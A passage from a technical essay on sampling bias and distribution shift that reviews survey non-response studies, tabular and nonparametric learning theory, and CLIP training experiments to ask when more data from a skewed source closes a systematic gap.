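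Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* and note that an analyst needs outside information or modelling assumptions. Direct measurements of ρ therefore come from the few cases where someone later learns the true average.

### Vaccine surveys and an election poll

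*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of US adults with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses.

| Survey | Average size | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
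| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overestimated the vaccination rate. In April, the Facebook survey had a quarter of a million responses but an effective sample size below 10. A random sample of nine people has a typical error of about 17 percentage points. The small Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

A small sample does not make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel more carefully, drawing it from a random sample of postal addresses and giving panellists without home internet a tablet and a connection.

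The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users and did not weight its results by education. People with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39% of US adults, and people with this level of education were less likely to have had a vaccine. Household Pulse did weight by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, so education cannot be the whole explanation. Within groups of the same education and race, vaccinated people seem to have been more likely to answer. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible reasons, since neither survey adjusted for them.

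Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier version of this analysis on behalf of the team that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but the team had designed it to detect changes quickly and to compare places, and a constant bias affects neither. By early May, the survey ranked the states much as the CDC did, with a rank correlation of 0.8. In their simulations, ranking the states equally well would have taken a random sample of over 70,000 people early in the campaign, nearly 4,000 for 27 March (close to the survey's worst date), and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

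They also pointed out that ρ increased during the same spring, which should mean the data were getting worse, yet the rankings improved. Their other objection was that ρ has its simple meaning only if people understand the question and answer truthfully. If some respondents report a vaccination they have not had, the calculated ρ combines this error with the bias in who responds.

The reply is convincing about rankings, for which an effective sample size below 10 is clearly the wrong measure, but less so about trends. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated how fast vaccination was rising. By summer, even for ranking states, its 250,000 responses gave less information than 25,000 random ones would have.

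Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis for the 2024 presidential election, using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 US adults. The polling firm YouGov chooses respondents from its panel to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among all respondents, ρ for Trump averaged −0.0044 across the states. After an adjustment for who was likely to vote, it was −0.0030, compared with Meng's −0.0045 for 2016.

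The states differ greatly in sample size, but not in how much the samples are worth.

| State | Respondents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 85 | 12 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 17 |
| California | 4,035 | 13 |
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 |

Every state's effective sample size was between 12 and 22, which corresponds to an error of roughly 11 to 14 points. Texas had 50 times as many respondents as Vermont, but its estimate was only slightly more accurate. These figures come from the unweighted sample, which includes people who did not vote, so they overstate the errors of newspaper polls. They still show error levelling off at very small sample sizes, even though the survey already matched its respondents to the population.

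Because the bias had changed so little since 2016, Chooi could use the old ρ to correct the 2024 estimates. This reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. The correction would not have worked if Trump's supporters had become more willing to answer.

### Predictive models given up to ten million rows

Under covariate shift, the sample has the wrong mix of people, but the relation between inputs and outcome is the same as in the target population. A flexible predictive model can learn that relation from the skewed sample, so its error on the target population may keep falling long after an average computed from the same data has stopped improving.

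Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, ran the most direct test of this on eight tasks with tabular data (rows and columns). For each task they trained models on 10,000 rows, then doubled the number repeatedly up to about five million, and finally used the full training set of up to around ten million. Each training set contained all the smaller ones. They kept the same two test sets for each task throughout, one from the same source as the training data and one shifted. The shifted set came from a later period or, for a search engine, from queries with a different distribution.

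The table gives results on the shifted test sets for XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Six tasks use root-mean-square error (lower is better). The other two use average precision (higher is better), which measures how well a model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest.

| Task | Measure | 10,000 rows | Full training set |
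|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking Time | Error | 0.489 | 0.477 |
| Delivery ETA | Error | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| Maps Routing | Error | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Weather | Error | 1.616 | 1.407 |
| Jane Street (financial markets) | Error | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Istella (web search) | Error | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Bank Fraud | Precision | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| Flight Delay | Precision | 0.350 | 0.371 |

More data from the same source helped on every task, although the gain on Jane Street was tiny and most models stopped improving there at about a million rows. Neural networks showed similar trends. This is evidence against Chung and colleagues' statement that additional data fails for malignant gaps, at least in practice at these dataset sizes.

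The error falls as rows are added, but it may not fall to the level that fair sampling would reach. On Weather, going from 10,000 to 20,000 rows reduced XGBoost's error by 0.029, while going from 2.6 to 5.1 million reduced it by only 0.009. Even with ten million rows, we cannot tell whether this is ordinary diminishing returns or a curve approaching a lasting error, like that of the straight line fitted to x².

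### Selecting the model on the wrong data

All of these models also relied on data from outside the training set. Practitioners usually try many settings, such as the size of a neural network, how fast it learns and when to stop training, and keep the combination with the lowest error on a validation set, which they hold back from training. In the results above, the validation set resembled the shifted test set. For Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time, it contained between about 40,000 and 100,000 rows.

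Rubachev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with validation rows from the same source as the training data, keeping the training sets and the number of settings they tried the same. The change made little difference with small training sets, but from around a million rows onwards it could reverse the result. On Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time, neural networks selected on in-distribution validation data kept improving on the unshifted test set but got worse on the shifted one. The same selection did less harm to LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, which often still improved on the shifted test set, but more slowly.

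With the same training rows, error fell or rose depending on which much smaller validation set was used to select the model. Held-out data from a skewed source cannot be used to detect a systematic gap, and here selecting on them also led to a worse model. Selecting on target-like validation data, however, could reduce accuracy on the unshifted test set.

A separate experiment with 95,700 neural networks suggests why results on the two validation sets diverged. On the unshifted test sets, larger networks did better on almost all the tasks, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On the shifted test sets, networks with about 100,000 parameters did as well as any others on most tasks, even though the largest had around ten million. This is probably because large networks trained on plenty of data learn fine details of the training period that do not carry over to a later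 one.

Rubachev and colleagues also deliberately widened the gap. For Weather, they kept only the latest 10% of the training rows, all from late spring 2023, then validated the models on June and tested them on July. However many rows they drew from the spring window, none would contain July weather. For Flight Delay, they trained only on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on 2024. For Cooking Time, they used the earliest quarter of the data.

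Two kinds of model received between 5,000 and 40,000 target-like validation rows. A neural network used these rows only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes the training rows as part of its input and needs no further fitting, received the validation rows as additional examples.

The neural network was generally stable and even improved with more training rows. The number of validation rows had little effect on it. TabPFN gained a lot from the target-like examples when it had few others, but on all three tasks its accuracy on the shifted test set began to fall as it received more rows from the restricted source.

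One plausible reason is dilution. With 10,000 target-like rows and 10,000 from the skewed source, half of the examples resemble the test cases, but that share falls to 3% when the skewed source supplies 320,000. The neural network avoids this because it uses its target-like rows for a separate purpose.

Pretrained networks sometimes got worse with more data even without the artificial restriction. On Cooking Time, the error of the largest Kumo model, which works similarly to TabPFN, fell from 0.4850 with 10,000 rows to 0.4825 with 80,000, then rose to 0.4852 with 640,000. The shift may not have caused this rise, since a model may also have trouble using such a long input.

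### When does higher accuracy at home mean higher accuracy elsewhere?

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on many datasets and found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, in a roughly linear relation. This gave practitioners a reason to trust in-distribution validation data. Where the relation holds, anything that improves a model on its own source, including more data from that source, should also improve it elsewhere. The systematic gap can remain, because accuracy elsewhere may still be well below accuracy on the source. For example, a model might improve from 80% to 90% on its own source and from 60% to 70% elsewhere, which leaves the gap at 20 percentage points.

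Later work found exceptions. Teney and colleagues (2023) reported real datasets on which the two accuracies were sometimes inversely related. In Rubachev and colleagues' results, the two accuracies mostly rose together on small training sets but diverged on some of the large ones.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe one way the relation can reverse. It requires wrong labels in the training data, a model that memorises them, and nuisance features, which are inputs with no bearing on the label. The informative features of a mislabelled case point to its correct label, so to reproduce the wrong one the model has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to distinguish that case. These weights do limited harm on new cases from the same source, where the nuisance features vary around their usual values, but they can do great harm if those values shift.

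Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with 300 features, only one of them informative. They flipped 20% of the training labels and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. With more training data, the model's in-distribution accuracy rose and its out-of-distribution accuracy fell. When they left the labels correct, both accuracies rose as the training data grew.

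The shift moved each nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction that would hurt the fitted model most. Suppose a case has a score of 1, and each nonzero nuisance weight has a size of 0.1. With 20 such weights, the shift lowers the score by 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the prediction stays the same. With 50, it lowers the score by 1.25, and the prediction flips. In the simulation, larger training sets with wrong labels produced more nonzero nuisance weights, and larger ones.

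Their theorem makes this precise for a random shift with independent effects on the features. Let k be the number of nuisance features with a non-zero weight, let the sizes of these weights lie between τ and M, and let γ be the weighted average distance by which the shift moves the features against their weights. If no positive score is higher than C, and C is less than kτγ, then for every case with a positive score

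probability that the prediction flips ≥ 1 − exp(−k·(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

where σ here measures the random spread of the shift. As k grows with the other quantities fixed, the probability approaches 1.

The shift in the simulation is close to a worst case, because Sanyal and colleagues chose its direction after seeing the fitted weights. As they turned the shift away from that direction, the inverse relation gradually disappeared. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular to the weights, where there was no inverse relation. But natural shifts need not be random. If a model relies on a shortcut that stops working, the shift affects a feature with a large weight.

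The rise in error should also be temporary in this simulation, much as in Nakkiran's linear regression. The nuisance features contain no information about the label, so expected loss is lowest when their weights are zero, and a large enough training set from the same source would bring the fitted weights close to zero.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same inverse relation on images, but they varied the networks rather than the amount of data. In one experiment they trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects such as buildings in satellite photographs. In 90% of the training images, the type of object was paired with a particular region of the world, which gave the networks a shortcut. The researchers also added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on later images. The relation was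 positive among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. It was also positive without label noise, so the shortcut alone did not reverse it.

Memorised noise may not explain the results of the tabular experiments. Rubachev and colleagues stopped training when the validation error no longer improved, which should limit memorising whether or not the validation data are shifted. Yet when they used in-distribution validation data to decide when to stop, the networks still got worse on the shifted test sets.

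### Missing cases or a changed relation?

Error can also rise because the relation between input and label has changed. A model trained on more data from 2020 fits the 2020 relation more closely, and if that relation no longer holds in 2024, the closer fit may produce more error than a rough one. This change would not be covariate shift, so we could learn little from it about Chung and colleagues' malignant gaps.

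The simulation by Sanyal and colleagues is the closest to a pure case of missing inputs. Each nuisance feature has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and moves by only 0.25, but moving 100 of them together puts the cases about eight standard deviations away in the direction of the shift, where a training set of any realistic size contains no examples. The informative feature keeps the same relation to the correct label, although the training labels are noisy and the test labels are not.

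Among the experiments on real data, the restricted Weather task is the nearest equivalent, because summer conditions are largely absent from late-spring rows. But the 103 features cannot record everything that affects the weather, so the same recorded values may lead to different outcomes in May and July. Flight Delay is a more doubtful equivalent, because a flight on the same route at the same hour would have met less traffic in 2020 than in 2024, and its chance of delay may well have changed. Rubachev and colleagues say that the relation may have changed in Cooking Time too. It may also have changed in their main experiments, since most of the shifted test sets come from later periods.

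The surveys combine several problems. Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or phone number, so the other households were entirely absent from its data. Many of the people it contacted did not reply, which left their groups under-sampled. If vaccinated people replied more often than unvaccinated people of the same age, education and race, even a perfect model of the respondents would have been wrong about everyone else.

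## When does more of the same data close a systematic gap?

More of the same data can close a systematic gap if the model has the right form, because what it learns in one region also holds in the others. It can also close the gap if the training process samples every region at least occasionally and the model is flexible enough to learn each one separately. Chung and colleagues' claim that more data "fails for malignant instances" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

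### Models of the right form

Suppose the true relation is a straight line, y = a + b·x, plus random noise. The training inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and the test inputs between 0 and 1. With enough data from the upper half, least squares finds a and b almost exactly, so the fitted line is accurate in the lower half too. The error in the earlier x² example persisted because a straight line was the wrong form.

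A finite sample still pays a price for the gap, and Ge and colleagues worked out how large it is for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, d. They proved that if ordinary maximum likelihood uses n training cases and no target data, its excess error on the test distribution is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

c · Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant. Excess error here means the expected loss beyond that of the true model. The bound holds once n is large enough, and it does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

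The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information one case from the training distribution (S, for source) or the test distribution (T, for target) carries about the parameters. A case carries a lot of information about a parameter if a small change in that parameter would make typical observations much less probable. The inverse I_S⁻¹ therefore describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and I_T describes how much an error in each of them raises the loss on the test distribution. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it adds up these increases in loss. Without a shift, the trace equals d.

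Ge and colleagues also proved that, for any method applied to the same training cases, some true parameter value in a given neighbourhood makes the expected excess error at least Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/(50n). No method can therefore beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

For a straight line with noise of variance 1, a case with input x contributes the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, x²). Averaging over the two distributions gives

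I_S = [1, 0.75; 0.75, 0.583] and I_T = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.333]

The inverse of I_S is [28, −36; −36, 48], so

Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹) = 1·28 + 2·0.5·(−36) + 0.333·48 = 8

Fair sampling would give a trace of 2, so matching its error despite the gap takes about four times as much data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected extra squared error is about 0.0002 with 100 fairly drawn cases, 0.0008 with 100 cases from the upper half, and 0.0002 with 400 cases from the upper half. If a tenth of the training cases come from the lower half, the trace is 3.8 and matching fair sampling takes 1.9 times as much data.

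In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a linear regression has d normally distributed features, and the centre of the test inputs is a distance ‖α‖ from that of the training inputs. If both have the same spread, the trace is d + ‖α‖². With 100 features, moving the centre by ten standard deviations doubles the trace from 100 to 200. Twice as much data then makes up for the shift, even though no realistic training set would contain a case from so far out. Their general proof guarantees this only for sample sizes of the order of d³, or a million here, though the rate may well hold for much smaller samples.

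The amount of data needed rises steeply as the training inputs become less varied. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1, the trace for the straight line is 344, and the gap multiplies the data needed by 172. If they are all identical, I_S has no inverse and no amount of data determines the slope. The same problem occurs with the bank's feature that is 0 in every training row.

### Are very large models well-specified?

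Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because modern models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well-specified. If approximate well-specification were enough, more of the same data would close most systematic gaps in modern machine learning.

But a model family can contain the truth even when the training data cannot identify it. The earlier family x² + c·max(0, 0.5 − x) contains the true curve, but data from the upper half cannot determine c. The theorem does not cover such families, because it assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that the Fisher information is positive definite. Ge and colleagues leave removing these assumptions to future work.

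A region missing from the training data increases error far more for a richer family, even when the data identify the true relation. The table shows the trace for polynomials fitted to inputs between 0.5 and 1 and tested on inputs between 0 and 1. If the true relation is a straight line, all four families are well-specified.

| Fitted polynomial | Trace, fair sampling | Trace, upper half only | Data needed to make up for the gap |
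|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 8 | 4 times |
| Quadratic | 3 | 129 | 43 times |
| Cubic | 4 | 2,944 | 736 times |
| Fourth degree | 5 | 75,905 | about 15,000 times |

Each extra power gives the curve another way to bend below 0.5 while hardly changing above it. A larger model is closer to being well-specified, but it also needs more data to extrapolate accurately. Neural networks are not polynomials, and their training favours some functions over others, so these multiples do not apply to them.

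*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, in models with more parameters than training cases. It assumes that the true relation is linear and that the training inputs vary a lot in a few major directions and only a little in many minor ones. If the test inputs also vary mainly in the major directions, the excess error can fall in proportion to 1/n, as it would without a shift.

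They then constructed examples in which the test inputs vary equally in every direction. A ridge penalty that gives an error of order 1/n without the shift now gives an error that stays constant as n grows, and no choice of penalty does better than order 1/√n. Principal component regression, which finds the major directions and fits only those, still achieves order 1/n because the true signal in these examples lies entirely in the major directions. The minor directions get weaker as n grows, so the examples do not trace the learning curve of one fixed source, but they show that two methods can learn at different rates from the same data even when both use a correct model.

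### Regions that the training process draws too seldom

When a flexible model learns each region from nearby cases, its accuracy in a region depends mostly on how many training cases fall there. In the earlier town survey, a fair sample of 1,000 contains about 100 offline households, and the skewed survey needs about 9,100 draws to include as many.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, gives the corresponding rule for a nearest-neighbour method that chooses the number of neighbours separately at each input. Apart from logarithmic factors, its squared error at x is of the order of

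(n·p'(x))^(−r)

where r is 2/3 for one input variable and a function of bounded slope, and smaller with more variables. Since n and p'(x) appear only as a product, ten times the data exactly makes up for a tenth of the density. Until that data arrives, the squared error in the region is about 4.6 times what it would be under fair sampling.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, reached a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that penalises rough functions. They assumed that the density ratio p(x)/p'(x) is never more than B. For a family of functions with D dimensions and noise of variance σ², the error on the test distribution is then at most of the order of σ²·B·D/n, again apart from a logarithm. For richer families it is of the order of

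(σ²·B/n)^(2α/(2α+1))

where a larger α means smoother functions. In both cases n cases from the skewed source are worth about n/B fair ones, so a B of 10 costs ten times the data.

For the least favourable pair of distributions, no method can do much better, but many pairs are more favourable. When a tenth of the straight line's training inputs came from the lower half, the largest density ratio was 5, but the gap multiplied the data needed by only 1.9, because the cases from the upper half also helped determine the line in the lower half.

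The choice of method also matters. Without a shift, one optimal approach is to choose the best-fitting function among those no rougher than the truth. Ma and colleagues constructed shifted problems in which this approach has an error of at least order B³/n². If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3) across these problems, that error does not approach zero, while the error of kernel ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). For a fixed B, the lower bound goes to zero as n grows. The best penalty for kernel ridge regression gets weaker as B grows, so choosing it requires at least a rough idea of how skewed the source is.

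### As the sampling rate approaches zero

If the training process samples a region at a fraction ε of its proper rate, a flexible model needs about 1/ε times as much data overall to learn that region equally well. At one millionth of the proper rate, more data still closes the gap in theory, but the region is absent for most practical purposes.

The density ratio has no upper bound if the training density falls to zero at some point. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, covered such cases with a number γ, the transfer exponent. It is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

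P'(B(x, r)) ≥ C · P(B(x, r)) · (r/Δ)^γ

for practically every test input x and every radius r up to Δ, the diameter of the input space. B(x, r) is the set of inputs within distance r of x, and P' and P are its probabilities under the training and test distributions. The condition limits how quickly training cases thin out, relative to test cases, as we look more closely around x.

If the density ratio is bounded, γ = 0. If the test inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the training density is proportional to |x|^γ, the exponent equals the γ in that formula. If the training data is missing from a whole neighbourhood of some test input, γ is infinite.

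Kpotufe and Martinet studied classifiers with two possible labels. When there is one input variable, the label probability changes at a bounded rate, and the two labels are almost equally likely in only a few cases, the excess error from training data alone is of the order of n^(−2/(3+γ)). Halving this error takes 2.8 times the data when γ = 0, four times when γ = 1 and 64 times when γ = 9. As γ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and more training data barely reduces the error. No classifier can achieve a better rate across all problems of this kind, even if it knows both input distributions exactly.

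A model can sometimes learn a region that the training process has zero probability of sampling. Suppose the training inputs fill a square evenly and the test inputs all lie on one line across it. The training process hits the line with probability zero, so practically every test case is missing from training. But as more data is added, training cases fall closer and closer to the line, γ is only 1, and the error goes to zero. If the training inputs lie on the line and the test inputs fill the square instead, γ is infinite.

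Unbounded inputs with long tails can also slow learning. In one of Zamolodtchikov's examples, the test density falls as e^(−x) and the training density as e^(−λx), so large inputs are rarer in training when λ is above 1. For one input variable and a function of bounded slope, the error falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent equal to the smaller of 1/λ and 2/3. The shift does not change the rate up to λ = 1.5. Halving the error takes four times the data at λ = 2 and about 1,000 times at λ = 10.

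Whole kinds of task can be under-sampled in the same way. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, analysed a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on many small regression problems. It then solves new problems from a few examples in its input. When the mix of problems changes, the only part of their error bound that depends on the change is proportional to

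√((χ² + 1)·E)

where χ² measures how far the new mix is from the training mix, and E is the network's excess error on the training mix. With enough training problems and a large enough network, E goes to zero, and the effect of the shift goes with it. If all the new problems are of a kind that made up 1% of training, χ² + 1 is 100, and E has to be 100 times smaller to give the same bound as without a shift. If that kind never occurred in training, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

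### When a mismatch helps

Training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution is sometimes better. If the true relation is a straight line, taking half of the training cases at x = 0 and half at x = 1 gives a trace of 1.33, compared with 2 for fair sampling from the whole interval. Cases at the two ends determine the slope so well that the analyst needs a third fewer cases, even with none in between. This design would be a bad choice if the relation might be curved.

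A change in the test inputs can also make a model's task easier. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, call a shift "beneficial" if the model's error is lower on the test distribution than on the training distribution, and "malignant" if it is higher. In their experiments with linear models on images, blurring the test images was beneficial and adding noise to them was malignant. Both would be malignant under Chung and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether the distributions differ.

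A mismatch between training and test distributions can also help when computing time is limited. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, showed that if one-way functions exist, a matching distribution is not always best when the learner can use the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them.

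The proof starts from a class of functions that map n bits to one bit. A secret key of n bits determines each function, and the outputs look like coin flips to any efficient learner that sees uniformly random inputs. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n special inputs so that its outputs there spell out the key.

Suppose n = 100 and the test inputs are uniformly random. Only 100 of about 10^30 inputs are special, so a learner trained on the test distribution will practically never see one, and its predictions will remain close to guessing. A learner trained only on the special inputs will see all of them after roughly 500 draws on average. It can then read off the key and compute the function on every input, even though its training set omits nearly the whole test distribution.

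The random examples contain the necessary information, but extracting it takes too much computation. A learner with unlimited computing time could try all 2^100 keys, and about 7,400 random examples would be enough for it to reach 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction relies on a few examples being much more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist.

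Parity functions come closer to a natural case. A parity function is the product of a few bits out of many, each +1 or −1. If the bits are fair, no single bit is correlated with the product, so gradient descent gets little information about which bits matter. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, each bit in a three-bit parity has a correlation of about 0.22 with the product. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that with randomly biased inputs, gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn any function of a few out of d bits from about d² examples. With fair bits, the number of examples it needs depends on the function and can be much larger.

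Training only on biased inputs may still leave a gap. In experiments in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), ordinary networks trained on strongly biased bits quickly reached zero training loss but made substantial errors on fair ones. If each of 100 bits is +1 with probability 0.9, a typical training input is +1 in 84 to 96 positions, while a typical fair input is +1 in 40 to 60. Typical fair inputs are therefore practically absent from training, and more biased data would not supply them. The paper's remedy is to train first on biased inputs, which reveal the relevant bits, and then on fair ones.

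The table shows when more of the same data closes a systematic gap. Here, a "well-specified" model has a fixed number of parameters and can represent the true relation, and a "flexible" model can follow any reasonably smooth relation as the data grow.

| Model | Random gap | Under-sampled region | Absent region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified | Yes | Yes, at a fixed multiple of the data | Yes, if the training inputs determine every parameter; otherwise no |
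| Misspecified | Yes, down to the error of the family's best fit | No, the model settles on a fit weighted toward the training inputs | No |
| Flexible | Yes, but slowly if there is a long tail | Yes, with about 1/ε times the data for a region drawn at a fraction ε of its proper rate | No, unless training cases come arbitrarily close or the model happens to extrapolate correctly |

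## Do very large and varied training sets remove the problem?

Training sets collected from the web are so large and varied that they seem to include almost every kind of case. Models trained on them do well on tests that earlier models failed. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class and picking the closest match. Classifiers trained mostly on photographs had done badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects, but CLIP recognised many of them.

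A model trained on web-scale data may score well on sketches and paintings because it has learned to extrapolate to kinds of images it has never seen, or because the web contains so many sketches and paintings that they were never missing from its training data. A high test score is consistent with both explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers have to remove one kind of image from the training data and train a new model without it.

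### Training without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated natural images from renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images. Removing duplicates left about 200 million. An annotator labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous, counting an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of the real object. The researchers used most of these labels to train classifiers, and made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They set aside the other 127 million or so.

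They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images each. Some standard tests of drawings contained photographs, and vice versa, so they also used their classifiers to clean the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
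| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. Training on random web images gave almost the same accuracy on renditions, although only 8% to 14% of those images were renditions. CLIP therefore recognizes drawings largely because its training data contains drawings.

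Some ability to recognize renditions does carry over from photographs. Every rendition test has at least 200 classes, so guessing would be right at most 0.5% of the time, far below 17.8%. But part of that 17.8% may come from renditions that the classifier let into the training set. If 2% of the "natural" images were misclassified, that would be about a million images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets from 4 to 57 million images, and the larger sets did not close the gap. At every size, the model trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on equally many random web images on most rendition tests. More photographs can still help a model recognise drawings when this ratio is constant. If the web-trained model's accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, the other model's rises from 8% to 16%, although the difference between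 them doubles from 12 points to 24. They expect the ratio to hold for larger sets too, which is plausible but untested. LAION-2B, a later public set, is about 35 times larger than the largest set they used.

They also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total size fixed. The best ratio for accuracy on both together was between 1:3 and 1:1 according to their text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 according to a figure caption. Both ranges have a larger share of renditions than the web, where the ratio is roughly 1:4. When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on photographs evidently helps a model with drawings, but adding a small number of drawings helps more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

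In an earlier experiment, Mayilvahanan and others deleted the web images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP still generalised well. The new classifiers detected at least 11 million renditions still in the pruned data. The experiment had removed particular test cases and their near-copies but left many other images of the same kind.

### Concepts that the web seldom shows

Before these removal experiments, researchers mostly relied on counting how often concepts appeared in training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as "tench" and "churro", and counted each one in public training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. A training example counted only if its caption named the concept and a tagging model detected it in the image. Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant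 amount each time the concept became ten times as common. The table shows this for three CLIP models.

| Training set and network | Never | 1–10 times | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

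The model trained on LAION-400M was right 60% of the time on concepts with a count of zero. This would be strong evidence of generalisation into absent regions only if the counts were exact, and Udandarao and colleagues warn that their zeros are unreliable and leave them out of their main results. The tagging model accepted an image only when it was very confident, so it missed some, and a caption may use another name for the same aircraft or bird. Accuracy in this row is slightly higher at zero than at one to ten, which also suggests that many of the "absent" concepts were in the data.

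The counts are better evidence about under-sampled concepts. Concept frequencies were correlated across the four training sets used for CLIP, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though different teams had collected and filtered the sets differently. Concepts that are rare in one web crawl tend to be rare in the next, so a larger crawl often provides close to more of the same data.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts and compared models' accuracy on it with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 classes. A model with 204 million parameters, trained on Google's WebLI data, scored 78.5% on ImageNet and 54.6% on the rare concepts. A model with 877 million parameters, trained on the same data, scored 83.4% and 67.3%, so the difference fell from 24 points to 16. Many of the rare concepts are bird species and aircraft models, which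 would be hard to tell apart even if they were common, so frequency probably does not explain the whole difference.

### New combinations of familiar things

Even a training set that includes every object and every attribute will lack most of their combinations. A thousand objects and a thousand attributes make a million pairs. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) points out that LAION-400M has few or no images of a "melted apple" or a "tiny seat". These gaps matter little if models can generalize to such pairs from their parts.

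To test this, they gave each of two concepts, such as colour and shape, n possible values, giving n² combinations. They trained a network on only k combinations for each value and tested it on the rest. With 10 colours, 10 shapes and k = 2, the network would be trained on 20 combinations and tested on the other 80. This design let them vary the number of images per combination separately from the number of combinations.

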